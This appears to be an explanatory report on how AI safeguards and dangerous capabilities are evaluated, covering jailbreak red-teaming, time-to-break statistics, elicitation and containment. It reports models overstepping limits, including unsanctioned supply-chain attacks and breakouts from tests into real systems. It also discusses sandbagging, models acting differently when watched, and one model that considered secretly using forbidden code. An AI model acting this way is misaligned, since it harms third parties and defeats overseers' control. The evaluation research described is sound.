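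Researchers had already learned this from image classifiers, programs that identify what a picture shows. Tiny changes to a picture, often invisible to a person, could make a classifier mislabel it. Researchers tested proposed defences with the attacks that existed at the time. A defence could block those attacks without fixing the weakness, then fail against an attack designed for that defence. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) describe the problem as largely unsolved after a decade of work. They partly blame faulty evaluations, which hid the defences that really worked.

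They expect unreliable tests to be an even bigger problem for language models. Common test sets contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and some studies use as few as 40. By the rule of three, a model that resists all 40 could still fail on about 7 percent of similar prompts. Small choices in the set-up also affect the results. When Beyer and colleagues ran one automated attack on one small model, its success rate varied from 71 to 85 percent between reasonable configurations, and dropped to 47 percent when they left out the model's standing instructions.

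Attacks also differ in how much computation they use. With default settings, one standard automated attack uses about 256,000 passes through a model for each harmful request, while another uses at most about 60,000. A defence that stops only the second may have succeeded because that attack used less computation.

Fixed prompts also become outdated quickly. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, adapted published attacks instead of copying them, because developers patch the exact wording of attacks that circulate widely. An old list therefore tests how well a developer keeps up with published attacks, which is useful to know but provides little evidence of how a model would handle a new one.

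### Specifying the attacker

A test that allows for adaptation has to start by defining the attacker. In AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the developer first states what the safeguards must prevent and whom they must stop. The developer then describes the safeguards, collects evidence that they work, plans regular retests and decides whether all this is enough. AISI wants outsiders to gather or check the evidence.

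Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through this procedure for a hypothetical developer. Their threat model is a novice who has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The testers, or red team, should be better than this novice at evading safeguards and have at least the same resources. They may search the internet, use other AI models and spend a cash budget. They should also know as much about the safeguards as the novice could find out.

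How the red team is paid matters because testers who are bored or have a conflict of interest produce reassuring results. Clymer and colleagues pay contractors a wage plus a bonus for breaking the safeguards, and drop those who do much worse than the rest. Participants in a public bounty programme are paid only if they succeed. No tester should own shares in the developer, since a failed test could delay a profitable release.

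The red team may ask for the harmful information in any form and order, and it receives a score after each submission so it can learn from the result. The developer must not train the safeguards on the red team's attempts, apart from routine patching that would also happen after release. Otherwise the safeguards would become good at stopping this particular team, and the test would become a benchmark again.

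### What counts as a break

A reply that starts out cooperative may contain nothing useful, so Clymer and colleagues grade each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the same model's answer without safeguards. Anthropic uses a simpler version in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a study of filters that check a model's inputs and outputs. Its red team had to find one approach that worked on eight harmful queries, and an answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as high as one from a model without safeguards.

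The 50 percent threshold is reasonable for comparing two versions of a safeguard, but an answer's score is not necessarily proportional to its danger. An answer could score well by covering most of the background yet omit the one step that a novice couldn't work out alone, and a low-scoring answer could supply that step. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that a model's willingness to answer does not show that the answer is accurate or that a novice could use it.

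### Measuring success against effort

Clymer and colleagues plot a curve for each tester, with the time spent evading safeguards on one axis and the number of harmful requests fulfilled on the other. A single success rate would not show how much work the tester put in.

*Helpful to a Fault* (2026), a study of AI agents that assist with illegal tasks, applies survival analysis, the statistics that medical researchers use for time until death or relapse. Its discovery function is the probability that testers have found a jailbreak by the time they have tried s strategies:

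Dis(s) = P(S ≤ s)

where S is the number of the first strategy that works. The area under this curve summarises the result in one number, which is higher when jailbreaks come early. Suppose testers try ten strategies on each of two agents and eventually break 60 percent of the tasks on both. On the first agent every break comes with the first strategy, and on the second with the tenth. Adding up the share of tasks broken after each strategy gives 6 for the first agent and 0.6 for the second, although their final success rates are identical. However, this number treats a strategy that takes five minutes the same as one that takes five days, so a tester who uses it should also publish the hours.

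Effort matters for safety because people give up. Clymer and colleagues connect the two with an equation:

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unsafeguarded(r/Q)

Here p(t) is the chance that a misuse attempt succeeds after t days of work, r is the number of harmful requests answered, Q is the number a novice would make per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the total time spent evading safeguards to get r answers. The equation assumes that safeguards delay the novice but don't otherwise change what the novice does.

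Suppose a novice would make five requests a day without safeguards, but has to spend 0.4 days evading safeguards for each one. Thirty days of work would then yield 50 answers, as many as ten days would yield without safeguards. If the novice instead spends one day finding a universal jailbreak that works for every later request, thirty days would yield 145 answers, equal to 29 days without safeguards. How evasion time adds up over many requests therefore matters more than the time to the first success. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* recommends this kind of model because it lets a developer choose a limit on risk and then calculate how much effort safeguards must demand of an attacker.

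Account bans complicate the measurement because a red team that keeps losing its accounts spends less time attacking. Clymer and colleagues leave the accounts open, tell testers when they would have lost one, and add a time penalty. A separate team tries to get new accounts to measure how large the penalty should be. Experts then adjust the figure for illegal methods that the team cannot use.

### Hours that end without a break

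If a tester gives up on breaking a safeguard after 40 hours, the result shows only that this tester would have needed more than 40 hours, not that the safeguard is unbreakable. Statisticians call such an observation censored, because the study ended before the event happened.

Suppose ten testers attack a system. Three break it after 5, 10 and 15 hours, and the other seven stop at 40 hours. Averaging only the successful times gives 10 hours, which makes the system look far too weak. Counting the seven as if they had succeeded at hour 40 gives 31 hours, which is still too low. If the chance of a break is the same in every hour, the correct estimate is the total time divided by the number of breaks:

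(5 + 10 + 15 + 7 × 40) / 3 ≈ 103 hours per break

If nobody had succeeded in the full 400 hours, the rule of three would give a lower limit of about 133 hours per break (400 / 3), with 95 percent confidence.

The chance of success in each hour is probably not constant, because attackers learn as they go. A test in which ten people each work 40 hours gives no direct evidence of what one person could do in their hundredth hour. A report should therefore state both the total hours and the most hours any one tester worked.

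The Kaplan–Meier method avoids the assumption. At each break it multiplies the share of testers still unsuccessful by 1 − d/n, where d is the number who succeed at that moment and n is the number who were still trying. If two of the seven unsuccessful testers had stopped at hour 8, the share still unsuccessful after 15 hours would be

(1 − 1/10) × (1 − 1/7) × (1 − 1/6) ≈ 64 percent

The estimated chance of a break within 15 hours is therefore 36 percent, although only three of the ten testers succeeded. The estimate assumes that the two testers who left were typical of those who stayed. If the strongest testers leave for better-paid work, the estimate will be too low.

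These figures describe a single attacker, but a released model faces many. At 103 hours per jailbreak, 100 people working separately would find the first one after about an hour on average, and one of them might publish it. A developer estimating how long a safeguard will last in public should look at the fastest testers and the number of likely attackers, not the average time.

The number of red-teaming hours can also be uncertain. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an earlier study of such filters, Anthropic estimated the hours spent on a large red-teaming programme from activity logs. It divided the logs into periods, counted those with activity and set the period length to match what participants reported in a survey. Anthropic acknowledges that people may overstate their hours and that heavy traffic may be automated. Either error would make the safeguards look stronger than they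 were.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* instead counts queries, and only from users whose requests the filter refused more than 5 percent of the time. This excludes people who joined the programme for other reasons. But it would also exclude skilled attackers who rarely triggered the filter, and their work is especially informative.

### The best attack and the average attack

Averaging success rates over attacks understates the risk because attackers can choose which attack to use. Suppose nine attacks each work on 2 percent of harmful requests and a tenth works on 90 percent. The average is about 11 percent, but anyone who knows about the tenth attack will use it. An attacker can also try more than one attack on each request. If two attacks each work on a different half of the requests, their average success rate is 50 percent, but an attacker who tries both will succeed on every request.

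The tester should report the success rate of the best single attack and of the best combination of attacks that the threat model allows. When the tester tries many attacks, the highest measured rate will partly reflect luck, so they should rerun the most successful one on new requests.

### Public tests in 2025 and 2026

AISI says it has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. The time this took its experts varied enormously. Davies (2025), who leads the team's work, gave further examples in a conference talk, *State of Jailbreaks*. The Decoder reported the result for GPT-5.5.

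| System and type of request | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Earlier model, biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Model released six months later, biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| One model, biological misuse | About 5 hours |
| The same model, other harmful requests | About 10 minutes |
| Latest models from two developers | About 30 minutes and 5 hours |
| GPT-5.5, cyberattacks | 6 hours |

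The fortyfold increase between the first two rows isn't quite a like-for-like comparison. The ten minutes covers finding and applying an attack that was already public, but not the time its inventor spent on it, whereas the seven hours includes inventing a new one. If the new attack became public and the developer did not fix it, the next test might take ten minutes again. Davies calls time a rough metric and says that his team's methods improve whenever the defences do. Differences within one model, or between models of the same period, are therefore easier to interpret than the change over time.

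More capable models were not much harder to attack. AISI used attacks from a public competition run with Gray Swan AI, a security company, to compare models' resistance with their scores on a difficult science benchmark. Capability accounted for about 10 percent of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort developers put into them. The comparison uses average attack success rates, so the result might differ for the best attack on each model.

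FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, ran the large static test that Timm and colleagues describe. The researchers broke known jailbreaks into 67 components and recombined them into 1,000 random attacks and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer. The test used 360 harmful requests, split evenly across five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than 75 percent of the requests in at least one area.

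| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The last two costs are lower bounds because the search found nothing. They apply only to someone searching at random with FAR.AI's tools. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary for general readers, therefore calls the ranking a floor and says it does not certify any model as secure.

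Grading errors probably make the counts too low. In a check against human labels, the automatic graders wrongly flagged 2.3 percent of unsuccessful attempts and missed 23.6 percent of successful ones. If those rates applied evenly, an attack would have to work on about 98 percent of requests to score above 75 percent. The misses must be uneven, because the graders missed 33 percent of successful attempts in biology. Applied evenly, that rate would make a score above 75 percent impossible, yet the test found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for the older Grok 4.3. Even so, some attacks that deserved to count as universal may have scored too low.

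Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that adapt to the target's responses, because running them at this scale would cost too much. AISI's results suggest how much this exclusion matters. GPT-5.5 also resisted all 1,500 static attacks, but AISI had needed only six hours to find a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including tasks for agents. According to OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6, as relayed by the security vendor Penligent, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before release, some within hours, and they did not appear to reduce the model's performance on public hacking benchmarks.

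The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the static results may partly reflect real repairs. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks on GPT-5.6 before release, and FAR.AI tested the released model. OpenAI also updated GPT-5.5 after AISI's attack, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. Despite the fixes to GPT-5.6, AISI expected further red-teaming to uncover similar attacks, so a developer should not treat a clean static result as evidence that a skilled attacker would need a long time to find a new attack.

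Tests for universal jailbreaks can also miss narrower ones that matter. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch because of an alleged jailbreak limited to certain cyber tasks.

### People and programs as attackers

A person can notice an odd refusal and invent an approach that no existing program would try, but a program can make far more attempts. Anthropic's human red team worked on eight harmful queries, whereas *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with automated attacks for 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. The larger set is better for finding gaps in coverage. AISI has seen models answer some malicious requests without a jailbreak, and a test with eight queries could easily miss those.

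In FAR.AI's test, each expert-chosen attack was about 12 times as likely as a random one to be universal against Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as likely against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Random attacks and the expert's attacks did best in nearly the same areas on these two models (a rank correlation of 0.93). An automated random search may therefore be a good way to find the areas where an expert should spend time, at least on poorly defended models. Neither approach found a universal attack on the two strongest models, so the test cannot show whether the same is true of them.

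In February 2026 AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A threat model in which only unsophisticated attackers use automated tools would therefore be out of date.

The AISI and FAR.AI results don't show how much a stronger attacking model would change a test's result, because AISI's hours come from human experts and FAR.AI's attacks did not adapt to the target. A tester could measure this by changing only the attacking model and keeping the target, the requests and the budget the same. Until then, a test with an automated attacker should name the model it used, and the developer should repeat the test when a much better one becomes available, because the result will otherwise become outdated, as a fixed list of prompts does.

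### If a determined attacker always wins

AISI's perfect record of breaking systems could be used to argue that safeguard tests are pointless. The argument holds for tests that measure only whether someone can break a system, because if experts break every system, the result is always the same.

Systems still differ in how much effort it takes to break them, but this difference matters less once the first person has succeeded. Ten minutes with a public attack is within almost anyone's reach, while seven hours of specialist work is not, and AISI expects a novice to need far longer. In the worked example, however, finding a universal jailbreak took a whole day but added only that one day to a month-long project. If someone else publishes the jailbreak, the attacker saves that day too.

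The effort needed to find a jailbreak therefore protects people mainly when the developer also detects and closes jailbreaks quickly. If the developer closed each jailbreak within a day, and the next took another seven hours to find, an attacker would have about one hour of an eight-hour day left to use it. A safeguard test should also measure how quickly the developer responds. Clymer and colleagues propose giving variations of a successful jailbreak to several testers and measuring how long they keep working while the developer patches the system. They also propose continuing red-teaming after release, when many more people are looking for weaknesses.

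In one simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly appeared. With the settings used, the risk took three months to cross the danger threshold, which left enough time for a developer who could respond within one month. The settings are illustrative, and the argument that the developer has time to respond works only for harms that take weeks of help from the model. If a few answers are enough, the harm may happen before anyone notices the jailbreak, and the developer has to rely much more on preventing the first successful jailbreak.

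An attacker can also switch to another model. If one model's safeguards cost $14,000 to break and an equally useful model's cost $58, the stronger safeguards do little to protect the public, although their test result is still correct. AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models delay cheap, widespread misuse and give society time to prepare. That benefit is greatest while no poorly defended model has the same dangerous ability.

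## Finding the upper limit of what a model can do

A jailbreak can only give an attacker what the model is capable of producing, so a developer also needs to know how much harm the model could do without its safeguards. Testers measure this with dangerous-capability evaluations, where a low score is reassuring only to the extent that they tried hard to draw out the model's full ability.

Suppose a developer thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack some dangerous ability. If the model has it, a thorough team would find it 95 percent of the time. When that team finds nothing, the chance that the model has the ability falls to about 5 percent. If a hurried team that would find it only 30 percent of the time finds nothing, the chance is still about 41 percent.

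Some low scores come from faults in the test. When AISI reviewed 6,390 transcripts from its agent tests, it found problems including refusals and faults in tool use. An agent that declines a task or can't get a tool to run will score zero whether or not it has the skill.

### Prompts, tools and computation

Better prompting is the easiest way to improve a result, and a careless prompt can hide an ability. In some of its July 2026 cyber runs, AISI set up the prompt incorrectly, so to the agent the task appeared solvable only by going beyond the permitted scope. An agent that respected those limits might have given up without showing what it could do. Any user can match a tester's best prompt, and people share good prompts, so testers should include gains from prompting under every threat model.

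Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it tools, stores its notes and lets it try again after a mistake. How much it helps depends on the field. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, a model whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download. Web browsing had substantially improved OpenAI's earlier results in biology, but extra scaffolding did little for gpt-oss in cybersecurity. An API customer can build scaffolding as elaborate as the tester's, while someone using the consumer app mostly has the developer's tools. A thief with a copy of the weights can add any tools, but has to find the computers to run the model.

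Giving an agent more computation can change its score greatly. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports the effect of raising the number of tokens agents could use. The time horizons in the table are like METR's, but use a success rate of 80 percent instead of 50.

| Tasks | Token budget | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering benchmarks | 1 million to 10 million | Results about 25% better |
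| Mathematics and academic questions | 1 million to 5 million | Results about 22% better |
| Narrow cyber tasks, one recent model | 2.5 million to 50 million | Time horizon up from 40 minutes to 4 hours |
| Narrow cyber tasks, current frontier | 2.5 million to 50 million | Time horizon up from about 2 hours to 14 |
| Healthcare benchmark | Beyond the usual budget | No improvement |

On the cyber tasks, a twentyfold increase in the token budget made the estimated time horizon six or seven times as long. AISI found that tasks which take a person longer also take an agent more tokens, even when counting only the successful run that used the fewest. It estimated from a fitted relationship that a task ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens, so a low limit cuts off the longest tasks first. For example, no model finished AISI's 20-hour network takeover task with a budget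 below 30 million tokens.

Testers used to have a good reason to set low token limits. According to AISI, many older models stopped improving early because they lost track of their work and recovered badly from failures, so a bigger budget mostly added expense. Newer models gain more from extra tokens, so a low limit understates both their ability and their rate of progress. For models released over the past year, the trend in cyber horizons was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. At that ratio, a doubling time of four months on the smaller budget would be two and a half months on the larger one.

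Attackers can afford this much computation. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports on Zero Energy, AISI's simulation of a well-protected company network. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. At that rate, 50 million tokens cost about $115.

Several short attempts can't replace one long attempt. Ten attempts of 3 million tokens use as much computation as one of 30 million, but all ten would have failed at the 20-hour network takeover. When a single attempt has some chance of success, repetition helps attackers who can tell which attempt worked. A hacker can usually tell whether a break-in succeeded, but someone with ten conflicting answers about a laboratory procedure may have no way to choose between them. Wallace and colleagues had several copies of their model vote on the answers to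 biology questions, and the scores did not improve.

### Removing refusals and training for the task

Developers also test versions trained not to refuse, which they call helpful-only models. The released gpt-oss scored zero on one set of long-answer biology questions because it refused to answer them. After training that rewarded compliance and made it better at biology, it did better than the human experts. Rewarding compliance cut the refusal rate on unsafe prompts to nearly zero without harming general performance.

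People have already published "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models, so anyone testing an open-weight model should assume that attackers will have an uncensored version. Someone who steals a closed model's weights could make one too. Ordinary users of a closed model usually can't retrain it, but they can try to jailbreak it or split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. OpenAI therefore used a helpful-only version of o3 to estimate the most that such users could get from the model.

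Training a model on the dangerous task itself can reveal an ability that ordinary prompting misses, but it is harder for others to replicate than prompting because it requires access to the weights or a fine-tuning service, suitable data and considerable skill. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues hid abilities by training models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the abilities through further training, without using the password. A few high-quality demonstrations were often enough to recover an ability fully, and training on one hidden skill could bring back others. Training that only scored the model's answers, without showing it good ones, also often worked but was less reliable.

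This result is encouraging for testers, but nobody can write good demonstrations of a skill that no human has. The hidden abilities also came from only one kind of training, so the result is weaker evidence about a model that deliberately underperforms.

Training can also teach a model an ability it didn't have. AISI found in October 2026 that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard, but that fine-tuning might undo it. If a score rises after fine-tuning, the tester may not know whether the training revealed an existing ability or created a new one. The difference matters a lot for a claim about people who can only send the model prompts, but not for a claim about thieves who can fine-tune it themselves.

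### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make it as dangerous as a sophisticated attacker could. Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported refusal rates, which measure how the released version behaves but not what an attacker could turn it into. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps millions of dollars. This attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch but could do a lot of further training on an existing one.

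The researchers trained the larger of the two gpt-oss models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. They trained it for biology with a web browser and specialist data, and for cybersecurity on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. They compared the results with those of helpful-only o3 and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

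On OpenAI's internal biology tests, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. It also ranked below o3 across OpenAI's internal biology and cyber tests combined. On four external tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 on average and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. It fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

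OpenAI rates a model's biology capability as "High" if the model could give novices meaningful help that would enable them to create known biological threats. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Both findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

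The second finding is more secure. OpenAI gave gpt-oss extra training and tools that it did not give the rival open-weight models, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. This made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, yet it was still only slightly ahead.

The conclusion that the model was below High is open to more criticism. It relies heavily on comparison with o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below that level. By then the company was treating a newer system, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, and a comparison with it would have shown how close gpt-oss came to a system at that level. OpenAI also did the retraining itself, on a model it wanted to release. It kept the retrained weights private, which was sensible for security, but outsiders can't check whether a different team could have got more out of the model. Because nobody can recall published weights, the test would also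 have to anticipate methods that attackers will invent for as long as people use the model.

Despite these weaknesses, the study is much better evidence than a refusal rate, because it tests an attack that a real adversary could carry out.

### Results before and after safeguards

Testing a helpful-only model measures the capabilities that would be available if the safeguards failed, while testing the released model measures how well the safeguards work. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a FAR.AI article, argues that companies should report both, and that most were reporting only one.

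One study illustrated the idea with four models that are now old. It measured knowledge with weapons-related chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. It then reworded the questions as realistic dangerous requests and counted how often the models complied. The thresholds were 60 percent for knowledge and 20 percent for compliance.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Compliance with dangerous requests | Relative to the thresholds |
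|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% | Above both |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% | Above for knowledge only |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% | Below both |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% | Below both |

Judged by compliance alone, o1 looks as safe as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. But the knowledge scores show that jailbreaking o1 or stealing its weights would expose more dangerous knowledge than the same attack on the other two. Bowen and colleagues therefore conclude that o1 appears safe to offer through a controlled API, provided OpenAI protects the weights. If evaluators measured only knowledge, o1 and GPT-4o would look equally dangerous, even though GPT-4o was far more willing to help.

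The researchers call the thresholds arbitrary, and a small change could move a model into another category. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was only five points below the knowledge threshold, so slightly better elicitation might have put it over the threshold. The researchers had no access to model versions without safeguards, so they used mild questions as a proxy. They recommend giving government institutes such versions, under strict security, so that outsiders can check companies' claims.

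### GPT-6 Astra without its cyber classifiers

AISI had this kind of access to GPT-6 Astra before its public release. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) describes a test with the model's cyber classifiers (filters that detect and block misuse) switched off, so that AISI could see what the model would attempt if nothing intervened. AISI gave the model a cybersecurity exercise and used other language models to simulate everything it interacted with, so no action reached a real system.

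Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on software outside the exercise in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Nobody had asked for these attacks. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally carried them out.

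The result is strong evidence that the underlying model may do this when given a similar task. It does not mean that the released product attacks someone in 29.2 percent of its uses, since most users never give it a hacking exercise. In realistic browsing and office settings, OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take unauthorised or destructive actions.

The released product also has safeguards that the test left out. OpenAI combines trained refusals with classifiers and later detection of abuse. If the safeguards stopped 99 percent of the attacks, about 0.3 percent of runs like AISI's would still end in a completed attack, compared with about 3 percent if they stopped 90 percent. Finding out which figure is closer would require a test with the safeguards on.

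The simulation may also have affected the rate. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment, which it sometimes treated as approval. An attentive person could have said no. AISI regards simulation awareness as the main limitation, since a model that notices signs of a simulation may act more freely because nobody can get hurt, or more carefully because someone is watching. AISI still thinks the model might attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

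The figure isn't an upper limit on misbehaviour either. AISI drew on earlier incidents to design the test, and it describes finding new kinds of failure as an open problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

### How large a safety margin to leave

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 of its completed runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

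AISI describes the results as the models' minimum capabilities, because better scaffolding, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve them. The results are not a minimum for how well the models would do against a real company, because the test network had no human defenders, one of the usual Windows protections was off, and a misconfigured router gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended.

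A developer who wants to allow for later improvement in elicitation can require that

measured ability × expected later gain < danger threshold

Suppose the developer considers a model dangerous once it can complete eight-hour cyber tasks. With the small token budget, AISI's estimate for the current frontier was about two hours. Doubling that to leave a margin would give four hours, and the model would pass. But the larger budget alone raised the estimate to 14 hours. A developer should therefore test with the larger budget first, then leave a margin for methods nobody has tried. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, the developer doesn't yet know what level to add that margin to.

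The size of the margin also depends on how the developer releases the model. A company that controls access can retest the model when elicitation improves and strengthen the safeguards if necessary. The margin for an open-weight model has to last as long as anyone uses the model. Computation will probably become cheaper in that time, so a small group may become able to afford attacks that only a government could afford at release. Past improvements can help developers choose a margin, but AISI's mistaken forecast for Zero Energy is a reason to choose a generous one.

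Running an agent for longer is fairly cheap. At the median cost, 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy come to about $2,000, far less than the cost of the five months of expert work needed to build the range. The runs take time, with a median of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 for GPT-6 Astra. Task-specific training costs much more, since the attacker OpenAI simulated had a computing budget in the millions. It is reasonable to expect long runs in any serious test of dangerous capabilities, and task-specific training when the threat model includes someone who can obtain or fine-tune the weights. AISI is also trying to predict high-budget results from cheaper runs.

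### Preventing harm during the test

Testing a capable agent with its safeguards off can cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal cybersecurity evaluation and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations, because a misconfiguration had left another company's test environment connected to the internet. On 4 August, two testing organisations reported further cases, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). One of them, AISI, reported July runs in which its agents targeted real people and organisations.

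AISI's agents already had open internet access for downloading tools, so they did not need to escape, and they did not. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was surprised that AISI had not restricted the network. With the misuse filters off as well, he found attacks on real targets unsurprising. OpenAI says the prompt identified the networks in scope and named several systems that were out of scope. However, AISI had not specifically told the agents to avoid deceiving people or misusing their internet access.

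AISI was also slow to detect the unauthorised activity, which began on 25 July. It discovered the activity only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and then stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, and it accepts that it was too slow to reconsider the risk of open internet access as models improved.

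Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, explains that ordinary software testing is a poor guide here because an agent that fails at a task, unlike an ordinary program, can keep planning, trying tools and looking for another route. If the intended route doesn't work, a connection to the outside world becomes useful to the agent. Lu proposes nested containment, in which testers can relax safeguards inside an inner test environment while an outer boundary that the agent can't change stays in force. The outer controls don't have to be as capable as the agent, since a rule that blocks internet access works without any understanding of the agent's plan.

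An independent verifier should then check that the boundary works. This might have caught the misconfiguration in Anthropic's case, and perhaps the router error in Zero Energy. Lu also recommends silent monitoring, which records the agent's actions through a one-way channel so that the findings never reach the agent. When an action needs judgment, several different supervisors, human or AI, assess it before it goes ahead.

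Stopping an agent may not stop any tasks it has scheduled or work it has given to other agents. Lu's shutdown procedure therefore tracks and cancels this work and revokes the agent's access. Even a perfect shutdown can't undo effects outside the boundary, so preventing an escape deserves more effort than responding to one. After its incident, AISI had to work with GitHub to remove what an agent had left there.

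Lu proposes this design without testing it, and acknowledges that several supervisors may overlook the same risk. But the design's main elements address failures that occurred in July. AISI has since begun adding tighter network controls and real-time monitoring, and OpenAI has introduced isolated test environments with restricted network and tool access.

Containment can lower a model's score by cutting off internet access that a real attacker would have. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access. Testers can restore some realism by putting copies of useful tools and documents inside the contained environment. They should report any access the agent still lacked and allow for it in the safety margin.

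## When the model recognises that it is being tested

The closed networks and simulated companies that keep a test from causing harm can also reveal to a capable model that it is being tested. This can undermine the results, because tests of dangerous capabilities depend on the model trying to succeed, and tests of propensity depend on it acting as it would in ordinary use. Poor prompts and missing tools can also hide an ability, but testers can fix those with more work. If a model is underperforming on purpose, it may continue to do so despite that extra work.

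### Recognising a test and acting on it

A model can have evaluation awareness without changing its behaviour. If it sandbags, its dangerous abilities look weaker than they are. In a propensity test, the measured rate of misbehaviour is too low if the model behaves well only when it thinks it is being watched, and too high if it misbehaves more because it thinks the scenario is fictional.

The size of that error depends on two differences. Let a be the share of runs in which the model suspects a test, w its rate of misbehaviour in those runs, and u its rate in all other runs. Then

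overall rate = a × w + (1 − a) × u

If only a differs between the test and real use, the error is

real rate − test rate = (a in the test − a in real use) × (u − w)

Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 70 percent of test runs and 10 percent of real tasks, and misbehaves 2 percent of the time when suspicious and 10 percent otherwise. The test would give a misbehaviour rate of 4.4 percent, less than half the true rate of 9.2 percent. If the two misbehaviour rates were swapped, the test would give 7.6 percent and the true rate would be 2.8 percent. If suspicion made no difference to behaviour, the test would be accurate however often the model recognised it.

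Developers often publish the share of runs in which a model recognises that it is being tested, but not how this awareness affects its behaviour. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises Claude Mythos 5.2's system card (the developer's safety report) for reporting figures on awareness but giving almost no estimate of the direction or size of its effect.

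A model can also adjust its behaviour to monitoring without considering whether it is being tested. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) uses "metagaming" for any reasoning about grading, rewards or monitoring that lie outside the scenario the model has been given. In one run, a model that had been told not to use code considered using it secretly, then decided against it because someone might inspect the record. Such a model might behave well in a closely monitored deployment and badly in one where it believes nobody keeps logs.

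### Stated reasoning, direct questions and internal signals

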